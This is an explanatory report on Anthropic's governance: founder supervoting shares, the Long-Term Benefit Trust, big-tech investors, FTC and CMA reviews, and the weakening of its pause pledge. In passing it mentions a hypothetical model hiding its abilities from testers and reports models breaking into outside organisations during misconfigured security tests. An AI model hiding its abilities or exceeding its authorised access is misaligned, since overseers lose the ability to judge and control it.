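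Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the founders' Class F share gains voting weight when Anthropic issues more Class A shares, so it would still cast 50.1% of the votes if the company issued another billion. Many technology founders, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, hold shares with extra votes, but they usually lose some power when they sell them. Anthropic's founders could sell most of their stock and still control ordinary votes.

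Anthropic's seven founders had a practical reason to want supervoting shares. They had split the company roughly evenly, so each had only a modest stake by the time it went public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Including options, the seven together owned about 13% of Anthropic after the listing. If every share had carried one vote, Amazon and Google together would have had more than twice as many votes as the founders.

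The seven founders control the Class F share jointly through Founder LLC, where each has one vote. Four of them can decide how to vote the share on most matters, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of at least three others to get his way. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's 50.1% of the vote is generally split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A shareholders. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If holders of 60% of the voting Class A shares support it, it also gets 60% of the founders' block and passes.

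The founders can also vote their own Class A shares however they like. These shares give each founder 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express, or about 11% for all seven. When they agree, they cast about 61% of ordinary votes.

### Who can block whom when choosing directors

On a hypothetical board of seven, the trust chooses four directors and shareholders choose three. If every outside investor with a vote supported a candidate who promised to release models faster, they would cast about 39% of the vote, so the founders could defeat the candidate without using any of their own Class A shares. Amazon and Google could not vote.

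The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors without a vote from the founders, and it has no vote on the other three. If the two groups disagree about releasing a model, the trust's directors can outvote the rest. Mowshowitz notes complications with one of the trust's seats, which could matter in a close vote.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. An Anthropic spokesperson said in December 2023 that the trust couldn't remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, and they might refuse because they owe duties to shareholders as well as to the mission. The trust could then replace them with directors who would.

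This makes a sudden dismissal like Sam Altman's at OpenAI less likely. After that crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability had been a key aim but that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

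The founders also have some influence over how Anthropic finds directors. Because the trust elects most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is Anthropic's president and board chair, and a member of Founder LLC. The trust still chooses who fills its own seats, but a founder can help decide which candidates get serious attention.

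At the time of the October filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Both have run or overseen large organisations in heavily regulated settings. Neither made his career in AI research, so the committee probably relies on Anthropic's own staff or outside evaluators to tell it how dangerous a model is.

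### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, at the end of the funding round that Spark Capital led. It wanted its directors to balance shareholders' interests with the public's when the company's decisions would have effects "far beyond Anthropic", as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it. The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a group of experts in AI and ethics to gain control of the board over time.

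The trust has five seats, and trustees can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. This means neither investors nor the public can appoint trustees, but Anthropic gets a say in who oversees it.

At the end of 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic planned for it to elect three. According to the timetable quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a discussion of the company's legal charter, the trust would gain its full powers on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TheWrap reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion by December 2023, so the trust could have had its majority as early as the second half of 2024.

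The word "determined" left the board some control over the timing, since the eight months began only when the board formally decided that the company had reached the threshold. The board could also have treated promised investment differently from money already paid. In July 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* still described the trust's control of a majority of seats as a future step, although the site may have been repeating an old description. By the time of the listing, the trust had the right to elect and remove a majority of the board.

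As the trust gained power, its membership changed. In December 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, and Zachary Robinson, who had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Robinson and another founding trustee, Kanika Bahl, left in January 2026. By July there were four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who works in global health
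- Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve

Anthropic was still looking for a fifth.

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have relevant knowledge. Cuéllar helped lead a California working group on frontier models, and Bernanke knows how governments respond when a crisis spreads through the economy. They would be well placed to judge, for example, whether Anthropic should sell a model to a foreign government. They would find it harder to judge a claim that a new model was hiding its abilities from testers. If Anthropic's scientists disagreed about that claim, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe, and most of those scientists would own shares in the company.

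### Who can overrule the trust

Long before the listing, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell how many votes this would take or which stockholders would have them.

He claimed only that anyone who read the full agreement might find the trust had no real power. He also thought that even a strong agreement might not be enough. A trust like this has to be able to act against people who stand to lose huge amounts of money, and OpenAI had shown that power inside an AI company doesn't always follow the legal documents.

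In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure to be better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. Stein-Perlman was therefore right that investors could end it, though they would need broad agreement.

The new share classes changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders do so if the employees support them. Employees vote on this through their Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity.

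Suppose the trust replaces two directors to stop the release of a model, and all seven founders think this is a mistake. The founders can't reverse the decision in an ordinary shareholder vote, because the Class F share has no say over the trust's directors. They need the employees' support to overrule the trust. Without it, the new directors stay and the release stops. Public shareholders can't overrule the trust by themselves, however much money the delay costs them. Amazon and Google could vote only where the law requires it, for example if Anthropic tried to change the terms of Class N to their disadvantage.

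The employees' votes are therefore an important safeguard, but the OpenAI crisis is a reason to doubt it. Most of OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive against a board that was trying to act for the mission. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, because many joined for its safety work. Those who have pledged the most stock to charity also have the most votes and have given up more of their own financial interest. But charities receive more money when the share price is high, so even employees who have pledged their stock have a reason to worry about a long delay.

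Anthropic has called the trust an experiment. According to The Standard, the company says its rules for what happens if the Class T share disappears are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose.

There's a good argument for letting someone overrule the trust. The trustees choose their own successors, so no election would remove them if they became careless or fell under somebody's influence. However, Anthropic has given the power to overrule it to the people the trust is supposed to oversee. A court, a regulator or an independent panel could have provided the same protection without giving the founders a say.

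### Protection from investors, but not from the founders

The structure protects Anthropic well against pressure from shareholders. No investor can take over the company by buying its stock, and an activist fund seeking higher profits can't replace directors. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the arrangement may make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that buyers of Class A stock can't change the result of a director election "regardless of how they vote".

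The protection will partly outlast the founders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins. After that, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, and the employees' Class E shares end. Class A shareholders then choose the directors whom the trust doesn't appoint. But the board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so an investor would need several years to replace all of those directors.

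The trust would then no longer have to contend with the founders' or employees' votes, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. He thinks this will happen only well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world, so the trust may become strongest too late for the decisions it was designed to influence.

Until then, much depends on the founders' judgement, because four of the seven can decide most ordinary shareholder votes. Power is less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of it, and a founder who thought a release was too dangerous could try to convince three colleagues. But the seven left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since, so they may share blind spots, including a belief that the world is safer when Anthropic is ahead.

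Each founder's holding was also worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation for their decisions, but they may still want a high share price because it would increase the value of their donations.

Even a unanimous vote by the founders to slow down wouldn't reduce the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers.

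### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. The government uses this label for suppliers it considers a danger to military systems, and the label can discourage defence contractors from using their products. The dispute was awkward for Amazon, Google and Microsoft because all three sell cloud services to the US military, but also sell Claude to their customers and own part of Anthropic.

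On 27 August 2026, a federal court in northern California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. The judge decided the case by summary judgment, meaning without a full trial, and closed it.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have changed its position to get this result. It won a judgment rather than settling, so it didn't need to offer the government concessions to end the case. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October, Amodei included the clash in a list of difficult decisions that he thought showed the company's good faith. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions required considerable sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

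The four big technology investors continued to put money into Anthropic that year, so none of them seems to have thought its dispute with the government made it too risky to own. Amazon and Google agreed to their largest investments in April. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more stock in November, less than three months after the ruling.

However, a company can keep investing and still press for a compromise in private. Amazon had a stake that would be worth more than $100 billion and a large business with the government, so it had good reasons to want the dispute to end quickly. Its chief executive could have called Amodei to say so without having any voting shares. At OpenAI, Satya Nadella's messages to Altman about new directors became public only through Musk's lawsuit, more than two years later. The investments and the court ruling don't show whether anything similar happened at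 Anthropic.

The dispute is better evidence about Anthropic's resolve than about its investors' restraint. The company held its position against the US government despite the consequences, which suggests that it could also refuse an investor's request if the founders cared enough about the issue. But an investor could usually apply pressure less publicly. The Pentagon's public label gave Anthropic something to challenge in court, whereas if a cloud company delayed a chip delivery or promoted a rival model more heavily, Anthropic would have trouble proving why.

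One critic argues that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, significantly affected Anthropic's lobbying on the 2024 California safety bill. He connects Anthropic's objection to a requirement to check the identity of computing customers with Amazon's interests. As a cloud provider, Amazon would have had to carry out these checks, so it plainly had a motive. But Anthropic had its own objections to the bill, and a shared position doesn't prove that Amazon asked for it. If the critic is right, Amazon influenced Anthropic's position on a technical rule that few people outside the industry noticed, and giving way on it would have harmed Anthropic much less than giving way in the Pentagon dispute.

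### Chip export controls after Nvidia's investment

Nvidia's investment tested Anthropic's independence more directly, because the two companies wanted different policies. Anthropic supports American export controls that limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia makes most of those chips and loses sales because of the controls.

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). As part of the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nearly a year later, Amodei still listed support for export controls among the decisions that showed what kind of company Anthropic was. He also mentioned its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Nvidia then bought more stock in the private sale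 alongside the listing, so Anthropic's position hadn't stopped Nvidia from investing again.

Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had stopped supporting the controls by then. Nvidia had invested in both labs, yet they ended up with different policies. Its investment evidently doesn't determine a lab's position by itself, though it could still have been one of OpenAI's reasons for changing.

Anthropic's consistency is only limited evidence that it acted on principle. Amodei was defending his company against a critic, and a company can support a policy in public while putting less effort into lobbying for it. The controls also make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Claude, and Amodei acknowledged that people could find ulterior motives for each item on his list. Anthropic may have kept its position partly because it was good for business, in which case it didn't have to choose between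 its principles and its profits.

Nvidia also had little power to change Anthropic's mind. At the $350 billion valuation reported at the time, $10 billion would have bought less than 3% of the company. Anthropic could train its models on chips from Google and Amazon, and Nvidia wanted to sell Anthropic more of its own chips. Amazon or Google would have much more power if either strongly opposed one of Anthropic's policies, because Anthropic relies on them for computing that it couldn't quickly replace.

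## What competition authorities found about these partnerships

An investor can pressure a lab privately, and outsiders may never hear of it. Competition authorities can learn more than most outsiders because they can order companies to hand over contracts and internal documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They did most of this work in 2024, when Anthropic was far smaller than it is now.

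### When a stake without votes gives influence

*Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains the three levels of control that UK merger law recognises. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of votes. The next is de facto control, where an investor decides a company's commercial policy in practice without a majority. The lowest is material influence, where the investor can significantly affect that policy but can't dictate it. The law includes the two lower levels because a company could otherwise avoid it by buying non-voting shares and relying on its contracts for power.

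The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) sets out where material influence can come from. An investor may have a board seat or enough votes to block important resolutions. It may also supply something the company can't do without, or threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company drops a plan. The CMA can also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. Suppose a lab cancels a cheap product for fear of annoying a cloud supplier that also owns some of its shares. That could count towards material influence even if the supplier hadn't asked for anything.

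Under the rules it applied in 2024, the CMA could review a deal only if the investor had influence over the company and either that company had UK sales of more than £70 million or the two together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. For a completed deal, the CMA had four months to start an in-depth investigation.

### What FTC staff saw in the contracts

In January 2024, the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was looking for evidence that cloud companies demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan*.

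FTC staff asked for the contracts and side letters, the companies' reasons for the deals, analyses written for senior managers, and anything the companies had given to other governments. The FTC published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025, based on material received up to September 2024. To protect business secrets, the staff removed most names and figures. Many findings therefore refer only to "at least one" partnership, and readers can't tell whether that means OpenAI's or one of Anthropic's.

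Khan's suspicion about spending was right. Press reports put Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at $3 billion or more, when Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and the lab's spending. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One also noted that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could use the machines itself or rent them to others if the lab ran out of money.

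The contracts varied more on exclusivity. OpenAI had publicly agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. At least one contract effectively required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so the lab couldn't release a new model through its own service first or keep a much better one for its own customers. This could affect safety as well as sales, because a lab might want to offer a new model only through its own service for a month so that it could watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly.

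At least one contract let the cloud company's executives advise the lab or consult with it, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The companies used these rights to different degrees. The staff also pointed out that one person had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Microsoft had no board seat of its own at OpenAI during those years.

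The documents reveal most about how sensitive information passed between partners. At least one cloud company received its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, including figures for sales that didn't go through its own cloud. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other's teams, and a company described these engineers as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One cloud company saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models became competitive. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another document mentioned the risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

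These documents are stronger evidence than the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, because they show that sensitive information regularly reached at least one cloud company by 2024. They don't show that the lab lost customers as a result.

In an interview published four days after Altman's dismissal, Nadella said Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared.

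FTC staff also found rare evidence of how long a lab needs to change suppliers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. Anthropic already uses several kinds of chips, which should make a move easier, but it would have far more computing to move than OpenAI had then.

Besides money, some labs got engineering help, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and discounts much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. The staff couldn't say whether other big customers had negotiated similar discounts. The deals may have left less computing for smaller developers. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing.

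### What the FTC left undecided

The fifth section of the staff's report lists possible effects to watch: less computing power and talent for other developers, higher costs for a lab that wants to change suppliers, and an information advantage for the cloud companies. The staff didn't judge whether the partnerships had reduced competition or whether anyone had broken the law, because they would have needed evidence from other companies in the market.

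Two commissioners thought even this went too far. Ferguson voted to publish the report, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he advised readers to skip the fifth section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support predictions about the whole industry. Yet he valued the description of the contracts and shared the worry behind the study. He wrote that the FTC had to make sure large technology companies didn't control AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

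Holyoak (2025), the other dissenter, agreed with him about the fifth section. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, she wrote that the study left no doubt that the cloud companies are important in shaping AI products. She suggested that the FTC might later ask whether such contracts could restrict free speech.

Ferguson's objection is reasonable, but it applies only to the predictions. The contract terms in 2024 are a matter of record, and they are more useful for judging how much power the investors had. Ferguson became the FTC's chair later that month. *Cloud and Competition Policy*, published by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke in August 2025, still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

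### Three UK cases, closed for different reasons

The CMA closed its three cases without an in-depth investigation.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Why the CMA couldn't review the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left undecided | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Google had no material influence |
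| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes | Microsoft's influence hadn't grown into de facto control |

Press coverage sometimes made these results sound more favourable than they were. The Independent, for example, ran the headline *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA decided only that it had no power to review the deal. Anthropic's worldwide sales in 2023 were $41 million, or about £32 million, so it would have failed the £70 million turnover test even if every customer had been British.

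The CMA therefore never decided how much influence Amazon had. It did say that Amazon's rights to advise Anthropic and be consulted on significant business issues could, in principle, contribute to material influence, according to the blog Competition Intelligence (2024), and that a computing contract could do the same if it made the lab dependent enough. By 2026, when Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months, a sales test of this size would hardly have been an obstacle, so a new investigation would have to decide how much influence Amazon has.

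The Google case is more informative because the CMA did examine influence. Google had no votes, no board seat and, as far as Anthropic knew, no past or present employee among the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But a side letter gave it the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The first version dated from October 2022, four months before the public learned of Google's stake and a month before FTX collapsed. The CMA came across these rights only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry.

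According to the CMA, other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and might not want what Google wanted. They included companies and funds with considerable expertise, so Anthropic had no special reason to defer to Google. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The contracts did not require Google's consent to any decision. Weil, another law firm, thinks the non-exclusive supply and distribution contracts were particularly important to the result.

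The CMA also read many internal documents from both companies, which showed frequent contact, mostly about technical matters such as getting Claude to run on Google's machines. It found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests or that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy. This is the best available evidence against the claim that a large investor without votes must be steering the lab behind the scenes. Its main weakness is its age, because Google's investment and the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google have since grown many times over. Other suppliers have also grown, so a new inquiry might still reach the same result.

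Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was closer, and the CMA took 15 months to decide the case. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, according to Macfarlanes, so the partnership would count as a new merger only if Microsoft had moved up to the next level of control. The CMA considered Microsoft's investment, its role in OpenAI's governance and its supply of computing power, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership*. It also looked at Altman's dismissal and return, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

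The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. But it described a "high level of material influence", as quoted in Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe*. It also warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

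That description fits Nadella's role in choosing OpenAI's new directors, since he could object to candidates but couldn't appoint a board himself. Microsoft has since lost its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so it probably has less influence now than the CMA found.

### The proposal that Google sell its AI stakes

In August 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department then proposed remedies, one of which would have forced Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

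The US Department of Justice proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would harm its ability to raise money. In March 2025 the department withdrew the proposal and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

Anthropic would have kept the money Google had already paid if Google had been forced to sell its shares. But buyers offer less when they know that a large shareholder has to sell, and a lower share price makes the next round of funding more expensive. To raise $3 billion, for example, Anthropic would give up 5% of its shares if investors valued it at $60 billion after the deal, but almost 7% if they valued it at $45 billion. It would also have lost a likely source of further investment.

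The government's proposal would have made Anthropic more independent of Google, and Anthropic's objection suggests that it valued the money more. Anthropic also depended on Google's chips, so it may have objected because it didn't want to side with the government against a supplier. In the same month that the government dropped the proposal, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in a round led by a venture capital firm, so the episode doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed without Google.

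### Critics of the conflicts of interest

Khan returned to the subject in November 2026, the week Anthropic went public. Lichtenberg reports that she told Axios the companies' stakes had created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic acknowledges the conflicts in its prospectus, describing them as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", but it and Khan disagree about how much harm they do.

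Lee Hepner made a more detailed argument in BIG, a newsletter about monopoly power. According to a Russian summary, *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга*, he started from the overlapping roles that Anthropic's prospectus describes. Google, for example, profits when Claude succeeds but also strengthens a competitor to its Gemini models. Links like this can give companies less reason to compete on price.

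Suppose Google could cut Gemini's price to win a contract from Anthropic's Claude, and the contract would earn either company $10 million in profit. Google would gain the $10 million but lose about $1.3 million through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic would have served the customer on Google's machines, Google might also lose $2 million of profit on the computing. Its net gain would then be about $6.7 million, a third less than if the two companies had no connection. Google would still want the contract, but it would have less reason to offer a deep discount. According to the summary, cross-ownership doesn't prove that the companies are deliberately avoiding competition.

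Hepner mainly worries that these connections could spread one company's trouble to the others. If investors lost confidence in the profits from AI, the value of labs, cloud companies and chipmakers could fall at the same time. A lab's richest backers might then cut their spending just when it needed them most. Savers who owned shares in several of these companies would also have spread their risk less than they thought.

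### The reply that investment creates competitors

An Amazon spokesperson told The Independent that by investing in Anthropic, "we're helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI". The technology industry association CCIA (2024) made a related argument against a UK merger review of the deal, noting that the CMA had counted more than 300 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude.

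That number makes the market look more open than it is at the frontier. In an internal document seen by the FTC, one company said only a few developers could surpass the best models of the time. The CMA called Gemini and Claude two of the leading models, and a customer who needs one of them can't replace it with just any of the other 300.

Amazon's reply is more convincing about Anthropic's own history. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic when it had few sales, and it grew into a serious competitor to Google and OpenAI. Customers would probably not have been better off if it had run out of money in 2024.

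But this argument supports the investment more than the conditions attached to it. A cloud company can fund a competitor's research without seeing its weekly revenue or controlling when it releases a model. Cloud companies might have offered less money or charged more for computing if they had received fewer rights. FTC staff couldn't tell whether the labs could have obtained the same capital and computing on simpler terms, so nobody has shown that the conditions were necessary.

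### Competition and safety are separate questions

Competition authorities examine whether customers will face higher prices, worse products or fewer choices. Neither the FTC nor the CMA set out to discover whether an investor had made a lab less safe, and a deal can be good for competition but bad for safety, or the reverse. Amazon says in its defence that it helped create another strong lab. That benefits businesses choosing between models, but people who think labs are racing too fast to make their models safe may see it as making the problem worse.

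If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, safety researchers might gain valuable time. But customers would wait longer for better products, and a competition authority might regard the agreement as collusion.

The UK decisions still provide some indirect evidence about safety. The timing of a model's release is partly a commercial decision, so if Google had been pushing Anthropic to hurry in 2024, the CMA had a fair chance of finding signs of it in the documents. It would have been less likely to notice pressure from Anthropic's own spending commitments, which could arise without any message from Google. Microsoft's "high level" of influence over OpenAI doesn't by itself show that Microsoft made the lab less careful, because an investor with the same influence could have insisted that the lab wait for safety approval. Particular events are better evidence,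 such as the test of GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had approved it.

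## Anthropic's pause pledge and the pressure to keep scaling

If outside money pushes a lab to scale faster, the effect should be easiest to see when the lab must choose whether to pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions. In February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, it dropped the promise to pause on its own. Later that year, though, it held back a model, interrupted some of its training and delayed its next large training run.

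### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It wanted rules for dangers that didn't exist yet, so it wrote them as if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would have to put a matching set of safeguards in place. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 dealt mainly with models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, to be filled in later.

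In its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling got ahead of the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. In the updated *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

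Suppose tests showed that a half-trained model could help a small group make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's filters for blocking such requests weren't ready. Under the pledge, Anthropic had to stop training until the filters were ready, even without an agreement with OpenAI or Google.

Some people inside Anthropic considered this policy binding. A critic of the company says employees told him so on more than a dozen occasions. They disputed that Anthropic had ever promised not to advance the frontier, but said he should hold the company to this policy.

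Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous content, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its own review of the policy's successes does not mention any training run that Anthropic had to stop, so the pledge may never have delayed the company.

### Dropping the promise to pause alone

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
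|---|---|---|
| A model becomes too capable for the existing safeguards | Anthropic must pause | No promise to pause alone |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic would define them later and then meet them | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry, and promises only what it thinks it can do alone |
| Safety goals | Requirements for training and launching models | Public targets, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |
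| Reports on risk | An early version in May 2025 | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause that requires a significant lead would seldom happen.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its tests had proved less conclusive than it expected. Claude knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the result was still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

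Anthropic had also hoped to use its findings to persuade governments and other labs to act. But governments moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for any company to build alone. The research organisation RAND describes the security needed to protect a model from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

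These are good reasons to expect that the old policy would soon have forced Anthropic to pause, but they don't explain why it should avoid pausing. A promise to stop when safeguards aren't ready matters most when the safeguards are out of reach. The argument also needs the premise that a pause by one lab does little good because the others continue, which is a claim about competition. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention investors, but it does say that the company met ASL-3 at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and warns that this might not be true of higher levels.

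In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still thought it was better to withdraw the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. He also agreed with another commentator that Anthropic had stopped pretending it would ever pause alone.

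If that commentator is right, Anthropic would have continued training in 2024 too, and the money it raised afterwards changed only what it was willing to admit. The employees' assurances suggest instead that at least some staff expected the company to stop. Both accounts are consistent with the public record because Anthropic doesn't appear to have had to choose between pausing and continuing before it rewrote the rule.

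By June the company was willing to support a pause under much stricter conditions. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop on the same terms. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

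### What restraint cost Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic nonetheless gave up some opportunities that a company interested only in growth would probably have taken. In April, for example, it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of selling it more widely. There is no public estimate of the lost sales, but the loss was probably smaller than the model's likely popularity suggests, because Anthropic was short of computing power and could use the same machines to serve customers of its other models.

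In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. It then stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, which it announced at the end of August. It didn't publish a cost for this either. Its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to unpopular models and stronger competition, not to the pauses.

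The best-documented sacrifice came on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, no particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

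Anthropic took several related steps:

- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was increasing this to well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
- It postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while tests continued.
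- It began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

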